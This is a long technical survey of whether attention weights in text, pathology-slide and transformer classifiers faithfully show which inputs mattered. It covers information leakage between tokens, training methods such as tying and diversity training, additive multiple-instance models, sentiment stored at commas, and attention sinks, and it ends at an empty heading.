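Irrelevant tokens can predict the answer even when agreement is high, because the comparison uses only the order of the tokens. In model A, "dreadful" has both the most attention and the highest logit, so the agreement is perfect, although every other token also predicts the answer. The two-stage account explains why a heat map often highlights sensible words, but even under this account, leakage can be severe enough that the model doesn't need those words.

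### A network in which leakage is impossible

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* proves a version of this account for a network that averages word embeddings without an encoder. The decoder coefficients w form a fixed vector of length 1, and there is no constant b. A learned query vector q gives each word s the score q · E_s, where E_s is the word's embedding.

The proof measures a word's relevance by its signed frequency F_s, which is its occurrences in positive texts minus its occurrences in negative texts, all divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. A word is irrelevant if F_s is zero, completely positive if it occurs only in positive texts, and completely negative if it occurs only in negative texts.

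At the start of training, all the output logits are close to zero and the attention is nearly uniform. Each occurrence of a word in a positive text therefore pushes its embedding along w by the same amount, and each occurrence in a negative text pushes it back equally far. After one step of size η, the embedding is

E_s ≈ E_s(start) + (η/2) F_s w

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 tokens, and "dreadful" occurs 20 times in negative texts and never in positive ones. Its signed frequency is −0.02, and a step of size 100 lowers its token logit by 1. If "film" occurs 30 times with each label, its logit hardly changes. This example compresses the first of Snell and colleagues' two stages into a single step.

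In the theorem, the embeddings then stay fixed and only q is trained. The theorem assumes that each text contains exactly one completely positive or completely negative word and that all its other words are irrelevant. With high probability, q grows without limit, so the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the highest-scoring words. If the direction of q converges, the relevant word is among the highest-scoring words in its text.

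Irrelevant words could still tie with it for the highest score. The paper proves that q cannot give all words equal scores. It also proves that no irrelevant word ties if the solution that selects only relevant words separates them from the rest by a clearly wider margin than any other solution. According to the paper, this should hold when, for instance, all the relevant words have the same signed frequency.

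The theorem's numerical conditions are far from those used in practice. The size of the first step must be at least four times the square of the number of tokens in the dataset, or 4 million for the 1,000 tokens above, and each embedding would then need more than 10¹²⁰ entries. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real networks. When all parameters were trained until convergence on IMDB and Yelp reviews, a word's logit rose with the share of its occurrences that were in positive reviews, and its attention score was higher the more one-sided that share was.

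However, before training, the researchers removed punctuation, very common words such as articles, and tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times, so they never tested many of the tokens that should be neutral. They found a similar pattern in a network with an extra layer that mixes information between positions, but they plotted the embeddings before the mixing. Leakage would appear only in the mixed vectors that the final attention layer averages.

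Even so, the theorem helps locate the cause. When each vector depends on only one word, training on whole-text labels can be enough to keep irrelevant words neutral and direct attention to relevant ones, without a word-level objective.

### How similar the hidden states are

If leakage is common, hidden states from the same text should resemble one another, and Mohankumar and colleagues found that they do. Conicity, their measure of how closely the hidden states align, was 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.13 and 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

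The random values mostly reflect text length. For T random vectors of equal norm, conicity is about 1/√T, which gives 0.25 for 16 tokens and 0.08 for 160. For vectors of equal norm, squared conicity is the average cosine between pairs. On IMDB this is about 0.48, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 60 degrees. That angle seems too wide to call the hidden states very similar, as Mohankumar and colleagues do.

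Conicity also can't show whether the hidden states share information about the answer or a component that is the same in every text, whatever its label. Comparing the average hidden state of positive texts with that of negative texts could distinguish the two.

Their figures on punctuation are more suggestive. Punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. In the Amazon reviews they made up 10.5% and received 34.0%, over three times what they would have received if attention were spread evenly. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that each hidden state may summarise the whole context instead of representing its own word. Their LSTM reads from left to right, so the hidden state at a full stop is a convenient place for a summary because the network has just read a complete sentence.

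Training raises the attention scores of tokens whose logits for the correct label are above average, so heavy attention on punctuation is a reason to suspect that the punctuation predicts the answer. The attention weights can't confirm this without the token logits, because the scoring function could also have learned to give full stops high scores by accident.

### Deeper networks

Adding recurrent layers gives the encoder more chances to spread information. In a single bidirectional layer, each half of a hidden state covers the text on only one side of the word. A second layer reads both halves at every step, so it can combine evidence from the whole text at any position.

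Tutek and Šnajder trained one-, two- and three-layer networks with additive scoring, then shuffled the attention weights. The table gives the F1 points lost.

| Task | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The loss shrank with each added layer on all four tasks. The networks' F1 before shuffling hardly changed with depth, except on 20 Newsgroups, where it ranged from 90.9 to 93.7. So the extra layers made the attention weights matter less but improved performance little if at all. Tutek and Šnajder call these results "far from conclusive", partly because they reused the settings that worked best for one layer for the deeper networks.

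Leakage could explain why shuffling the weights has no effect, but so could weights that were uniform to begin with. Tutek and Šnajder ran into the second problem in their early single-layer experiments with dot-product scoring. The attention always became uniform, and no change to the weights affected F1, until they gave the query vector larger starting values. The three-layer network for 20 Newsgroups lost nothing under either shuffled or uniform weights. Both explanations fit that result, so F1 scores alone can't distinguish them. The two may even be linked, since training does little to move attention away from uniform when the token logits are nearly equal.

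## Training models so that irrelevant tokens stay neutral

The ordinary loss does not reward a hidden state for representing its own word, and a recurrent encoder can spread information about the answer to every position. Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways of linking each hidden state more closely to its word. They still trained the networks only on labels for whole texts, without marking which words were relevant.

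### Four changes to the classifier

Let e_t be the embedding of the token at position t and r_t the encoder's output there. In the ordinary network, the hidden state h_t is simply r_t. The first change joins the embedding to the end of it, and the second, a residual connection, adds the two vectors entry by entry:

h_t = [r_t ; e_t]

h_t = r_t + e_t

With a residual connection, the token logit becomes

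z_t = w · r_t + w · e_t + b

Concatenation gives the same form, but with separate coefficients for the two terms. The term w · e_t depends only on the word, so it is the same for "film" in every review. But the encoder can still put the whole review's sentiment into r_t. Both changes therefore restore information about the word without removing information about the answer.

The third change, tying, adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between each hidden state and its embedding:

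(δ/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Tutek and Šnajder tried several values of δ between 1 and 30. Suppose that w has length 10 and δ is 10. Moving a hidden state 0.2 away from its embedding in the direction of w raises its token logit by 2. In a sentence of 17 tokens, doing this at every position adds 0.4 to the loss, while doing it at one position adds only 0.024. A single shifted hidden state is enough if it gets most of the attention, so the penalty favors keeping the evidence in a few positions and relying on the attention weights. The embedding of a word like "delight" may already decode to a high probability, in which case the network can use that word without adding to the penalty.

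Leakage is still possible with tying. If w were twice as long, half the shift would have the same effect on the logit with a quarter of the penalty. The penalty also applies to useful context, such as the effect of "not" on the hidden state at "good".

The fourth change adds a second task, masked language modelling. The encoder must predict the original words for a random 15% of the tokens, most of which are hidden. The score for each candidate word is the dot product of its embedding with the hidden state at that position. Tutek and Šnajder keep the embeddings frozen, so the network can do well only by making hidden states resemble the embeddings of the right words. They also adjust the task's weight to the length of the texts, because longer texts contain more masked words and the task could otherwise dominate training.

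It is less obvious that this task should reduce leakage. The encoder can predict a masked word only from other words, so the task trains it to move information between positions. The task also lets the hidden state hold the review's sentiment as well as the word's identity, whereas tying penalises any such addition.

### Results with tying

The table compares the ordinary network with the tied one, both with additive scoring. The last column gives the estimated mutual information between embeddings and hidden states for the most frequent words.

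| Task | F1 | Average decoded probability | F1 points lost under shuffled weights | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 → 83.5 | 0.712 → 0.586 | 5.0 → 18.0 | 2.32 → 4.87 |
| AG News | 95.9 → 95.0 | 0.887 → 0.615 | 3.9 → 14.6 | 1.94 → 4.08 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 → 91.4 | 0.811 → 0.577 | 14.1 → 43.2 | 1.57 → 3.99 |
| IMDB | 88.3 → 87.1 | 0.625 → 0.533 | 13.4 → 43.3 | 2.46 → 5.19 |
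| Anemia | 92.4 → 91.3 | 0.568 → 0.531 | 22.4 → 27.6 | 3.71 → 4.24 |

Tying lowers F1 by at most 1.2 points, and the other three measures all move in the intended direction on every task. The change on AG News matters most for the condition. A typical text there has 31 tokens, and tying reduces the minimum number that must be relevant for the network to meet the condition from 24 to about 7, which is plausible.

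Masked word prediction gives similar but less consistent results. With additive scoring, it lowers the average decoded probability to 0.630 on SST and 0.695 on AG News. With the same scoring, it raises the loss from shuffling to 66.0 points on 20 Newsgroups. It reduces accuracy more than tying does on SST (1.4 points) and Anemia (2.7 points).

### Where the changes fail

Residual connections lower the average decoded probability on every task with additive scoring, but raise it on four of the five with dot-product scoring.

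| Task | Additive, ordinary | Additive, residual | Dot-product, ordinary | Dot-product, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.755 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.534 |

The formula for the token logit makes this less surprising, since the encoder's term can carry the answer as easily as before. Even with additive scoring, the residual network averages 0.822 on AG News, although its mutual information there is 5.47, the highest for any task or method. High mutual information shows that a hidden state retains information about its own word, but the state may also contain the answer.

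Concatenation hardly makes the attention weights matter more on most tasks. With additive scoring, it changes the loss from shuffling by less than 1.5 points on four of the five tasks, but doubles it on 20 Newsgroups, from 14.1 to 28.2 points.

Tutek and Šnajder expect predictions to be more fragile when the average decoded probability is lower, but masked word prediction with dot-product scoring did not follow this pattern on SST or IMDB. It lowered the average, yet shuffling reduced the network's performance less than it reduced the ordinary network's (by 5.4 points against 6.5 on SST, and 18.5 against 22.9 on IMDB).

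### From neutral tokens to faithful attention

Tutek and Šnajder propose that, among models of similar accuracy, we should prefer the one with the lowest average decoded probability on texts it classifies correctly. But the average can fall simply because a network is less confident. Halving every token logit in model A would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.72, but all five tokens would still predict the answer.

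The results for shuffling help to rule this out, because halving all the logits would not change any labels and so could not increase the loss of F1. But that loss also depends on whether the irrelevant tokens have positive or negative logits, even when they are equally close to neutral. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in each text are relevant, with logits of 3 in positive texts and −3 in negative ones, and that the other tokens all have a logit of −0.1. With uniform attention, the output logit in a positive text is 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.04, so the network labels every text negative and F1 is 0. If the other tokens had a logit of +0.1 instead, the network would label every text positive, and F1 on balanced data would be 67.

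Something like this seems to have happened in the tied networks. With uniform weights, the tied network for IMDB has an F1 of 30.9, well below the 67 it would get by calling every review positive. For Anemia with dot-product scoring, the F1 is 0. So the size of these losses depends partly on whether the neutral tokens happen to fall above or below zero.

If the encoder had moved the sentiment of "dreadful" to the hidden state at "film", neither the average decoded probability nor the loss from shuffling would detect it. Tying makes this unlikely, because the hidden state at "film" would have to differ more from its embedding, and the higher mutual information suggests that hidden states usually stay close to their embeddings. This is reasonable indirect evidence that tied networks leak less information between tokens. The experiments did not include a direct test, which would have to compare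 the attention weights with the effect of changing the words themselves.

Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or masked word prediction to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but they don't claim that either is sufficient, and they call the result "by no means foolproof". They worry mainly that even one bad explanation could have consequences when people use it to make decisions. They want further tests on texts where people have marked the relevant words, and evaluations that involve human readers.

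Their results for deeper networks are preliminary, but tying has a large effect there. In three-layer networks with additive scoring, it raises the loss caused by shuffling from 0.7 to 13.9 points on SST and from 1.4 to 21.3 on IMDB. On 20 Newsgroups, however, tying lowers F1 by 3 points at that depth, and the effects of the other methods vary a lot from one depth to the next.

### More kinds of network and a list of sentiment words

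In his thesis, Tutek extends the experiments to plain recurrent cells, GRUs and LSTMs with one to three layers. He also tries tying with the absolute differences between the vectors, and with a mixture of absolute and squared differences. Tying raises mutual information consistently, with little variation between runs. Masked word prediction does not raise it consistently, its results vary a lot between runs, and it has a somewhat weaker effect on how much the attention weights matter.

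Changing the weights has the least effect on SST and AG News. Tutek attributes this to their short texts, in which a relevant word keeps a larger share of uniform attention. We therefore can't use these losses alone to compare leakage between two tasks.

The related journal article, *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022), reports that tying makes F1 fall 14 points further on average and raises the Brier score, a measure of error in the output probabilities, by 0.07. According to the thesis, these figures describe networks whose attention weights the researchers have altered, so they don't show that tying itself reduces accuracy. The Brier score is useful here because it depends less on which side of zero the neutral tokens lie.

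The article also reports that tying puts 53.6% more attention on words that people would consider important. The thesis measures this with a list of 6,800 positive and negative words. The thesis's values for each method add up to about 32, the number of texts in a training batch, so they are presumably batch totals. The table converts them to shares of total attention, averaged over the three kinds of cell and the three depths.

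| Method | Attention on listed words, SST | Attention on listed words, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 26% |
| Concatenation | 34% | 38% |
| Tying (squared distance) | 38% | 46% |
| Masked word prediction | 32% | 46% |

Even with tying, more than half of the attention goes to unlisted words. Tutek notes that the list is incomplete and thinks much of this attention goes to words that express sentiment only in film reviews.

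This evidence is mainly about whether heat maps look plausible, as the results for concatenation show. Concatenation raises the share of attention on listed words by about a third on SST and nearly half on IMDB. In the single-layer LSTMs, however, it barely changes the loss from shuffling on either task, so predictions depend on the attention weights about as much as before. The scoring function can now recognise sentiment words from their embeddings, but the decoder can still read the answer from any position.

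### Making hidden states less alike

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) groups tying and masked word prediction with the work of Mohankumar and colleagues, who had a similar motivation. They made the hidden states differ from one another instead of making them resemble their words. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the average of the previous ones. Their other method, diversity training, keeps the ordinary LSTM and adds λ times conicity to the loss, which penalises hidden states that point the same way. Diversity training lowers conicity from 0.68 to 0.20 on SST and from 0.69 to 0.08 on IMDB.

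After diversity training, shuffling the attention weights changes the output much more, and on several datasets removing hidden states in order of attention changes the predicted class after fewer removals. The first result follows partly from the training penalty itself. If all the hidden states have length 1, conicity equals the length of their plain average. Penalising conicity therefore shortens the vector that uniform attention would produce and moves its logit closer to that of a zero vector, whatever the words are. The vectors produced by shuffled weights average out to this same vector over many shuffles.

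Low conicity also does not guarantee neutral tokens. Suppose the hidden states in a long text have length 1, share a component of 0.2 in the direction of w, and otherwise point in random directions. Their conicity is about 0.2. If w has length 10 and b is zero, every token logit is 2, so every token predicts the answer.

Their test with rationales is better evidence. For each classifier, they trained a second network to select a rationale, a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the correct label. Accuracy on the rationales was within 5% of accuracy on whole texts. They measured the share of attention on the selected words.

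| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, no encoder | Attention on selection, ordinary | Attention on selection, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 35% | 62% |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 47% | 76% |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 44% | 57% |
| Anemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 61% | 74% |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 74% | 83% |

On SST, the selections also shrank from 24% to 17.5% of the text, so longer selections do not explain the increase in attention. This test comes closer than decoded probabilities to showing that attention falls on words the model can use, because the classifier's own outputs determine which selections succeed. However, several selections may be sufficient for the same text, so the original prediction need not have depended on a particular selected word.

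Diversity training also reduced the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews from 28.6% to 3.1%. In a sample of 200 Yelp reviews, annotators preferred the new heat maps in 72.3% of cases. Like the list of sentiment words, these results concern plausibility.

On SST and IMDB, the diversity-trained LSTM does about as well as a network without an encoder, which processes each word separately and so can't leak information between words. If the extra training removes everything the encoder contributed to accuracy, it would be simpler to remove the encoder. On Yelp and Diabetes, the encoder still contributes several points.

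### Giving each word a fixed score

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) multiply each term of the attention-weighted average by a learned score for the word:

s = Σ α_t s_t h_t

The score s_t depends only on the word at position t, so a given word has the same score in every text. In the simplest of the three versions, the network learns one multiplier per vocabulary word and applies it to the sum of the entries in the word's embedding. Another version learns a separate multiplier for each entry, and the third passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network.

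With a linear decoder, a token that gets all the attention now has the logit s_t(w · h_t) + b. If the score s_t for "film" is near zero, the hidden state at "film" can't predict the answer, even if the encoder has copied the answer there. But when the encoder has copied the answer there, the loss doesn't push the score towards zero, because a larger positive score reduces the loss if the hidden state favours the correct class in every review.

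Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method by deleting words from the text and rerunning the whole network, so their results concern input words. The table gives the simplest version's results, averaged over five datasets and five encoders. The gradient is the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to the attention weight.

| Ranking | Class changes after removing the top word: ordinary / scaled | Share of words removed before the class changes: ordinary / scaled |
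|---|---|---|
| Attention, additive | 8.4% / 7.3% | 44% / 39% |
| Attention × gradient, additive | 11.7% / 14.0% | 32% / 17% |
| Attention, dot-product | 5.4% / 4.3% | 60% / 52% |
| Attention × gradient, dot-product | 8.2% / 11.8% | 41% / 21% |

Scaling nearly halves the share of words that must be removed when words are removed in order of attention times gradient, and F1 stays about the same. The raw attention weights improve much less, and removing the most attended word changes the class less often than before. This follows from the formula, which now gives each word two weights, α_t and s_t. An ordinary heat map shows only α_t, while the gradient includes s_t. Scaling therefore produces a better explanation, but it doesn't make the heat map alone much more trustworthy.

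### Training the weights to look right

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for plausibility in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. They add one of three penalties to the loss of an LSTM classifier. The first is the entropy of the attention weights, which is lowest when all the weight is on one token. The second penalises disagreement with words that human annotators highlighted. The third replaces those highlights with a cheaper substitute, a simple rule that gives weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives. They then measure how well the attention weights separate highlighted words from the rest.

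The first two penalties made attention more plausible on hate speech, restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences, usually with little loss of performance when the penalty was weak. The third had little effect on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful or harmless depending on the context.

All three penalties apply to attention weights or scores, not to token logits. If training moved all of model A's attention to "dreadful", for example, the heat map would match a human annotator's choice, but the other four tokens would still predict the answer.

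The entropy penalty might even encourage leakage. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier must decide whether "Two children are on a rug" follows from a longer sentence about children on a rug with some wooden bricks. With a strong penalty, attention falls only on "with" in the longer sentence and "rug" in the shorter one. Yet the F-score over the whole dataset is still about 0.793 at that strength, down from 0.815. If attention is often this narrow, the hidden states at words like "with" must contain a lot of information from the rest of the sentence. A penalty that leaves the network only one position to read from trains the encoder to collect the evidence there.

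The number of encoder layers mattered more than the choice of penalty. Attention became less plausible under all three methods when the encoder had three or five bidirectional LSTM layers instead of one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper encoders suppress the information that attention needs to distinguish tokens, and doubt that attention in deep transformers can be made plausible in this way.

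## Transformers and other models with more complex decoders

The output logit is an average of the token logits only because the decoder is linear. Many models have nonlinear layers after the average. Transformers also apply attention repeatedly before decoding. The model most similar to the text classifier comes from pathology and uses image patches instead of words.

### Slides as bags of patches

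A scanned tissue slide can measure 40,000 pixels on each side, so researchers cut it into patches. Usually only the slide as a whole has a label, such as tumour or healthy. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) treats the slide as an unordered bag of patches. A network turns each patch into a vector, takes an attention-weighted average of the vectors and classifies the average. Researchers usually assume that a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is.

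This case is clearer than the sentence, partly because the network encodes each patch separately. The vector for a patch of healthy tissue can't include evidence from a tumour elsewhere on the slide, unlike the vector for "film", which can include evidence from "delight". Relevance also depends less on a reader's opinion, because a patch either contains tumour or doesn't, although the network isn't trained on patch labels.

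Ilse and colleagues acknowledged that attention weights are not the scores of a patch classifier, but considered them a proxy. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, reject their use as a proxy. Even on a healthy slide, some patches must receive attention, and typical healthy patches can receive a lot of it because they support the negative prediction. They also point out that, as with words, a large weight need not mean a large contribution.

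Their model, AttriMIL, scores each patch by

s_i = exp(u_i)(w · h_i)

where u_i is the attention score before the softmax. This is the contribution without the constant b and without the division that makes the weights sum to one. A patch with exp(u_i) = 2 and w · h_i = 3 scores 6 whether the slide has 500 patches or 5,000, while its attention weight would be roughly ten times smaller on the larger slide. The scores are therefore comparable across slides, and their sign shows which class a patch favours.

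AttriMIL also adds a loss penalty that pushes the highest patch score below zero on a healthy slide and above zero on a tumour slide. This is close to training the model directly to meet Tutek and Šnajder's condition, since no patch on a healthy slide is evidence of a tumour. Because a patch's score depends on that patch alone, similar healthy tissue should also score low on a tumour slide. The same penalty would not work for film reviews, because a negative review can contain real praise.

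### When the classifier is nonlinear

If the classifier after the average has several layers, the output is g(α_1h_1 + … + α_Th_T) for some nonlinear function g, and we can no longer split it into one term per patch.

Suppose each patch's vector is a single number and g(s) = 3 − 8|s|, which a network with two hidden units can compute. Two patches have the values 1 and −1 and receive equal attention. Either patch alone gives a logit of −5, or a probability of 0.007. Their average is 0, which gives a logit of 3, or a probability of 0.95, so the model is confident in an answer that neither patch supports alone. With a linear decoder, the output logit would have to lie between the two patches' logits. If we reverse the sign of g, each patch alone predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.993, but together they give it a probability of only 0.05.

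We can still decode a patch alone, but its vector may be far from any average the model computes in practice, and the decoded values no longer constrain the model's output.

Javed and colleagues raised this problem in *Additive MIL* (2022). Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, summarise their objections to reading attention through a nonlinear classifier. A large weight doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, a patch with a large weight may not be sufficient for the prediction, and two patches with moderate weights may be strong evidence only in combination. The remedy is to apply g to each weighted patch first and add up the results:

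z = g(α_1h_1) + … + g(α_Th_T)

Each term is now a patch's exact, signed contribution to the output. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary models, in which the nonlinear layers can let patches with low attention contribute substantially.

A drawback of the additive form is that g never receives two patches together. In the example above, each patch would contribute 3 − 8 × 0.5 = −1, and the output would be −2 instead of 3. The choice of a neutral point matters here too. A third patch with no attention would add g(0) = 3 and turn the prediction positive. Unless g(0) = 0, each of the thousands of patches with no attention adds the same constant, and a patch's score is informative only relative to that constant.

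Additive models seem to lose little accuracy. Afonso and colleagues compared one with an ordinary attention model at detecting tumours in lung tissue. The additive model ranked a random tumour slide above a random healthy one 96% of the time, and the ordinary attention model did so 97% of the time. Even so, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) write in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that most such models still offer only attention-based explanations, which do not faithfully capture how the model decides.

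### What survives inside a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates every vector at each layer. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has a separate set of attention weights for every position it updates. A single token therefore has many attention weights, and anyone drawing a heat map has to pick one or combine them.

Within one head, the weighted sum survives. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a head's output at position i as

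o_i = α_i1ṽ_1 + α_i2ṽ_2 + … + α_iTṽ_T

where ṽ_j is token j's vector after a learned linear map. In a model that generates text, the sum covers only the tokens up to position i. The outputs of the heads simply add up.

The difficulty is in getting from there to the prediction. Take a classifier that applies w to the final vector at one position. Let x be that position's vector before the last layer, and m the output of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Leaving out normalisation, the logit is

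z = w · x + Σ_h Σ_j α_j^(h)(w · ṽ_j^(h)) + w · m + b

with one inner sum for each head h. The double sum is the old identity once per head, but it is only part of the logit.

The first term comes from the residual connection, which carries the position's earlier vector past the attention heads. This vector holds what previous layers collected, and the last layer's attention weights don't affect it. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that in BERT, a widely used text transformer, information flows through these connections about three times as often as through attention. The third term, w · m, is a nonlinear function of the heads' outputs, so moving attention changes it in a way the sum doesn't show. Normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on all its parts, so one token's effect on the logit depends on what the other tokens added. Each ṽ_j also comes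 from a vector that earlier layers have mixed with others.

To account for all layers, Qiang and colleagues multiply a token's vector in each layer by the gradient of the class score and by the token's attention weight, then add the results across layers. Since the residual connection carries the same content from layer to layer, this sum can count one piece of evidence many times.

"Decoding a single token" is also ambiguous in a transformer. We could apply w to ṽ_j, which gives what one head would add to the logit if all its attention were on token j. Or we could use the logit lens, which applies w to the token's own vector as if the model's output were computed from it. The logit lens doesn't require choosing a head, but it can detect information that no head passes on and miss information that a head would map onto the direction of w.

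### Background patches that name the object

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied this kind of decoding to image classifiers. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, adds an extra class token, and predicts the label from the class token's final vector. Vilas and colleagues instead decoded every patch's final vector with the matrix the model uses for the class token. They used five pictures per class from a dataset in which people have outlined the objects, and counted how often the correct label ranked first.

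In a model called ViT-B/32, which chooses among 1,000 labels, the correct label ranked first for 60.73% of patches. In six other models, the figure ranged from 52.09% to 90.35%. When the researchers set all the attention between different patches to zero, the figure for ViT-B/32 fell to 0.12%, about what guessing would give. So identifying the object from a patch requires information from other patches.

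Background patches predicted the image's class almost as well as object patches did. To test whether this information came only from the object patches, Vilas and colleagues removed one kind of patch from the input and decoded the class from the rest.

| Patches decoded | Whole picture | Other kind removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

When the object's patches are removed, more than a third of the background patches still predict its class. Leakage from the object is therefore only part of the explanation, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that the model has learned which surroundings go with which class. They removed the patches after adding position information, so the remaining patches leave a gap roughly in the shape of the object, which the model might also use. In either case, the background patches contain real evidence about the label,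 but a person who marked only the outlined object as relevant would call them irrelevant.

These percentages do not show how much any patch influenced the prediction. The last layer computes the class token's vector using the patches' vectors from the layer before, so the final patch vectors that Vilas and colleagues decoded have no effect on the output. In every model they tested, the share of pictures with at least one patch that decodes to the correct class was higher than the model's accuracy, so some patches must decode to the correct class in pictures that the model gets wrong.

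One of the seven models has no such gap between decoding and use, because it averages the final vectors of all the patches and decodes the average. This is the simple classifier's design with uniform weights. Apart from normalisation, the model's output logits are the averages of the patches' logits. The correct label still ranks first for 52.09% of its patches, although this is the lowest share of the seven.

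Training a new decoder for the patches makes the problem worse. Vilas and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier for each position and layer. In some layers these classifiers found the correct label more often than the model's own matrix did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the model needed. Ranking patches by the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights worked much better. This gradient corresponds to the token logit in the simple classifier. Using this ranking, they could remove up to 60% of the patches without losing accuracy.

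### Sentiment stored at commas

Language models can store information about the answer at commas and full stops. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction in the models' vectors that separates positive from negative sentiment. They tested the effect of removing it in Pythia, a family of openly available models. The largest they used has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

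The researchers had the model classify the sentiment of sentences from SST and kept the correctly classified ones that contain a comma. They then erased the sentiment direction from the vectors at every layer. The logit difference is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

| Direction erased at | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| No token | 100% | none |
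| Commas only | 82% | 18% |
| All tokens | 62% | 71% |

Erasing random directions at all tokens changed both accuracy and the logit difference by less than 1%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas mediate nearly half of the effect on accuracy. Commas mediate only a quarter of the effect on the logit difference, which is still a substantial share for punctuation.

A second experiment tests the commas separately from the phrases before them. The model reads a short story in which one character hates parties, another loves them, and both receive an invitation. It then has to predict how one of them feels. Tigges and colleagues replaced vectors in this story with those from a version in which the feelings are reversed, holding all attention weights fixed. The logit difference fell by 38% when they replaced the vectors at the phrases but not their commas, and by 37% when they replaced only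 those at the commas.

In a version where a full stop ends each phrase, replacing the vector at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrase. The ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of unrelated text followed each phrase. The researchers expect such summaries to matter more in models that read longer texts.

### Is the comma irrelevant?

A person would say that the comma in "John hates parties," doesn't affect John's mood. Replacing it with a dash would presumably change little, whereas changing "hates" to "loves" would change the comma's vector and the answer with it. The experiment changed the output by changing that vector alone, so the vector is relevant even though the comma, as a word, is not.

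If a token counts as relevant whenever the model uses its vector, a comma whose vector holds the answer is relevant. The condition then excludes almost nothing, because any token with a high logit and a high attention weight would pass. The condition rules something out only if relevance is a property of the words themselves. In that case, a model must meet the condition before its attention weights can be read as showing which words mattered, and a transformer that summarises clauses at commas fails it.

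A heat map of such a model can still be useful if the reader knows how to interpret it. Pythia processes text from left to right, so the comma's vector can contain information only from the comma and the text before it. If the comma is dark on the heat map, the model used a summary of something earlier, probably the clause that the comma ends. In the bidirectional LSTM, as in BERT, the summary could be of any part of the text.

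The background patches, however, hold some evidence of their own, like the actor's name in a film review, so a heat map that shades them can be faithful. A user could learn from the map that the model may fail when the object appears in an unusual place.

### Tokens with high attention and little content

Attention can also mislead in the opposite way. Language models tend to give the first token of a text a great deal of attention whatever it is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token gets 0.708 of the attention on average but makes up only 0.142 of the heads' combined output. (They list exactly the same values for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. For the 1-billion-parameter model the values are 0.632 and 0.243.)

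They calculate a token's share of the output, its contribution weight, as

c_ij = α_ij(o_i · ṽ_j) / ‖o_i‖²

A token's contribution weight equals its attention weight times the length of its vector divided by the length of the output vector, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Contribution weights sum to one but can be negative. For example, if a head puts 0.7 of its attention on a sink with the value −0.2 and 0.3 on a word with the value 3, the output is −0.14 + 0.90 = 0.76. The sink then contributes about −18% of the output and the word about 118%.

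Sinks behave somewhat like this. Their vectors are short and tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. A head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and putting the weight on a sink lets the head add almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also cancel the small, noisy contributions of many weakly attended words. When they shrank the first token's vector towards zero, the model's next-token predictions became steadily worse.

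Tutek and Šnajder's condition allows a sink because it doesn't restrict the attention weights. The comma holds the answer and the sink mostly dampens what the other tokens add, but the two can look the same on a heat map, so the weights alone can't distinguish them.

### Testing contribution weights

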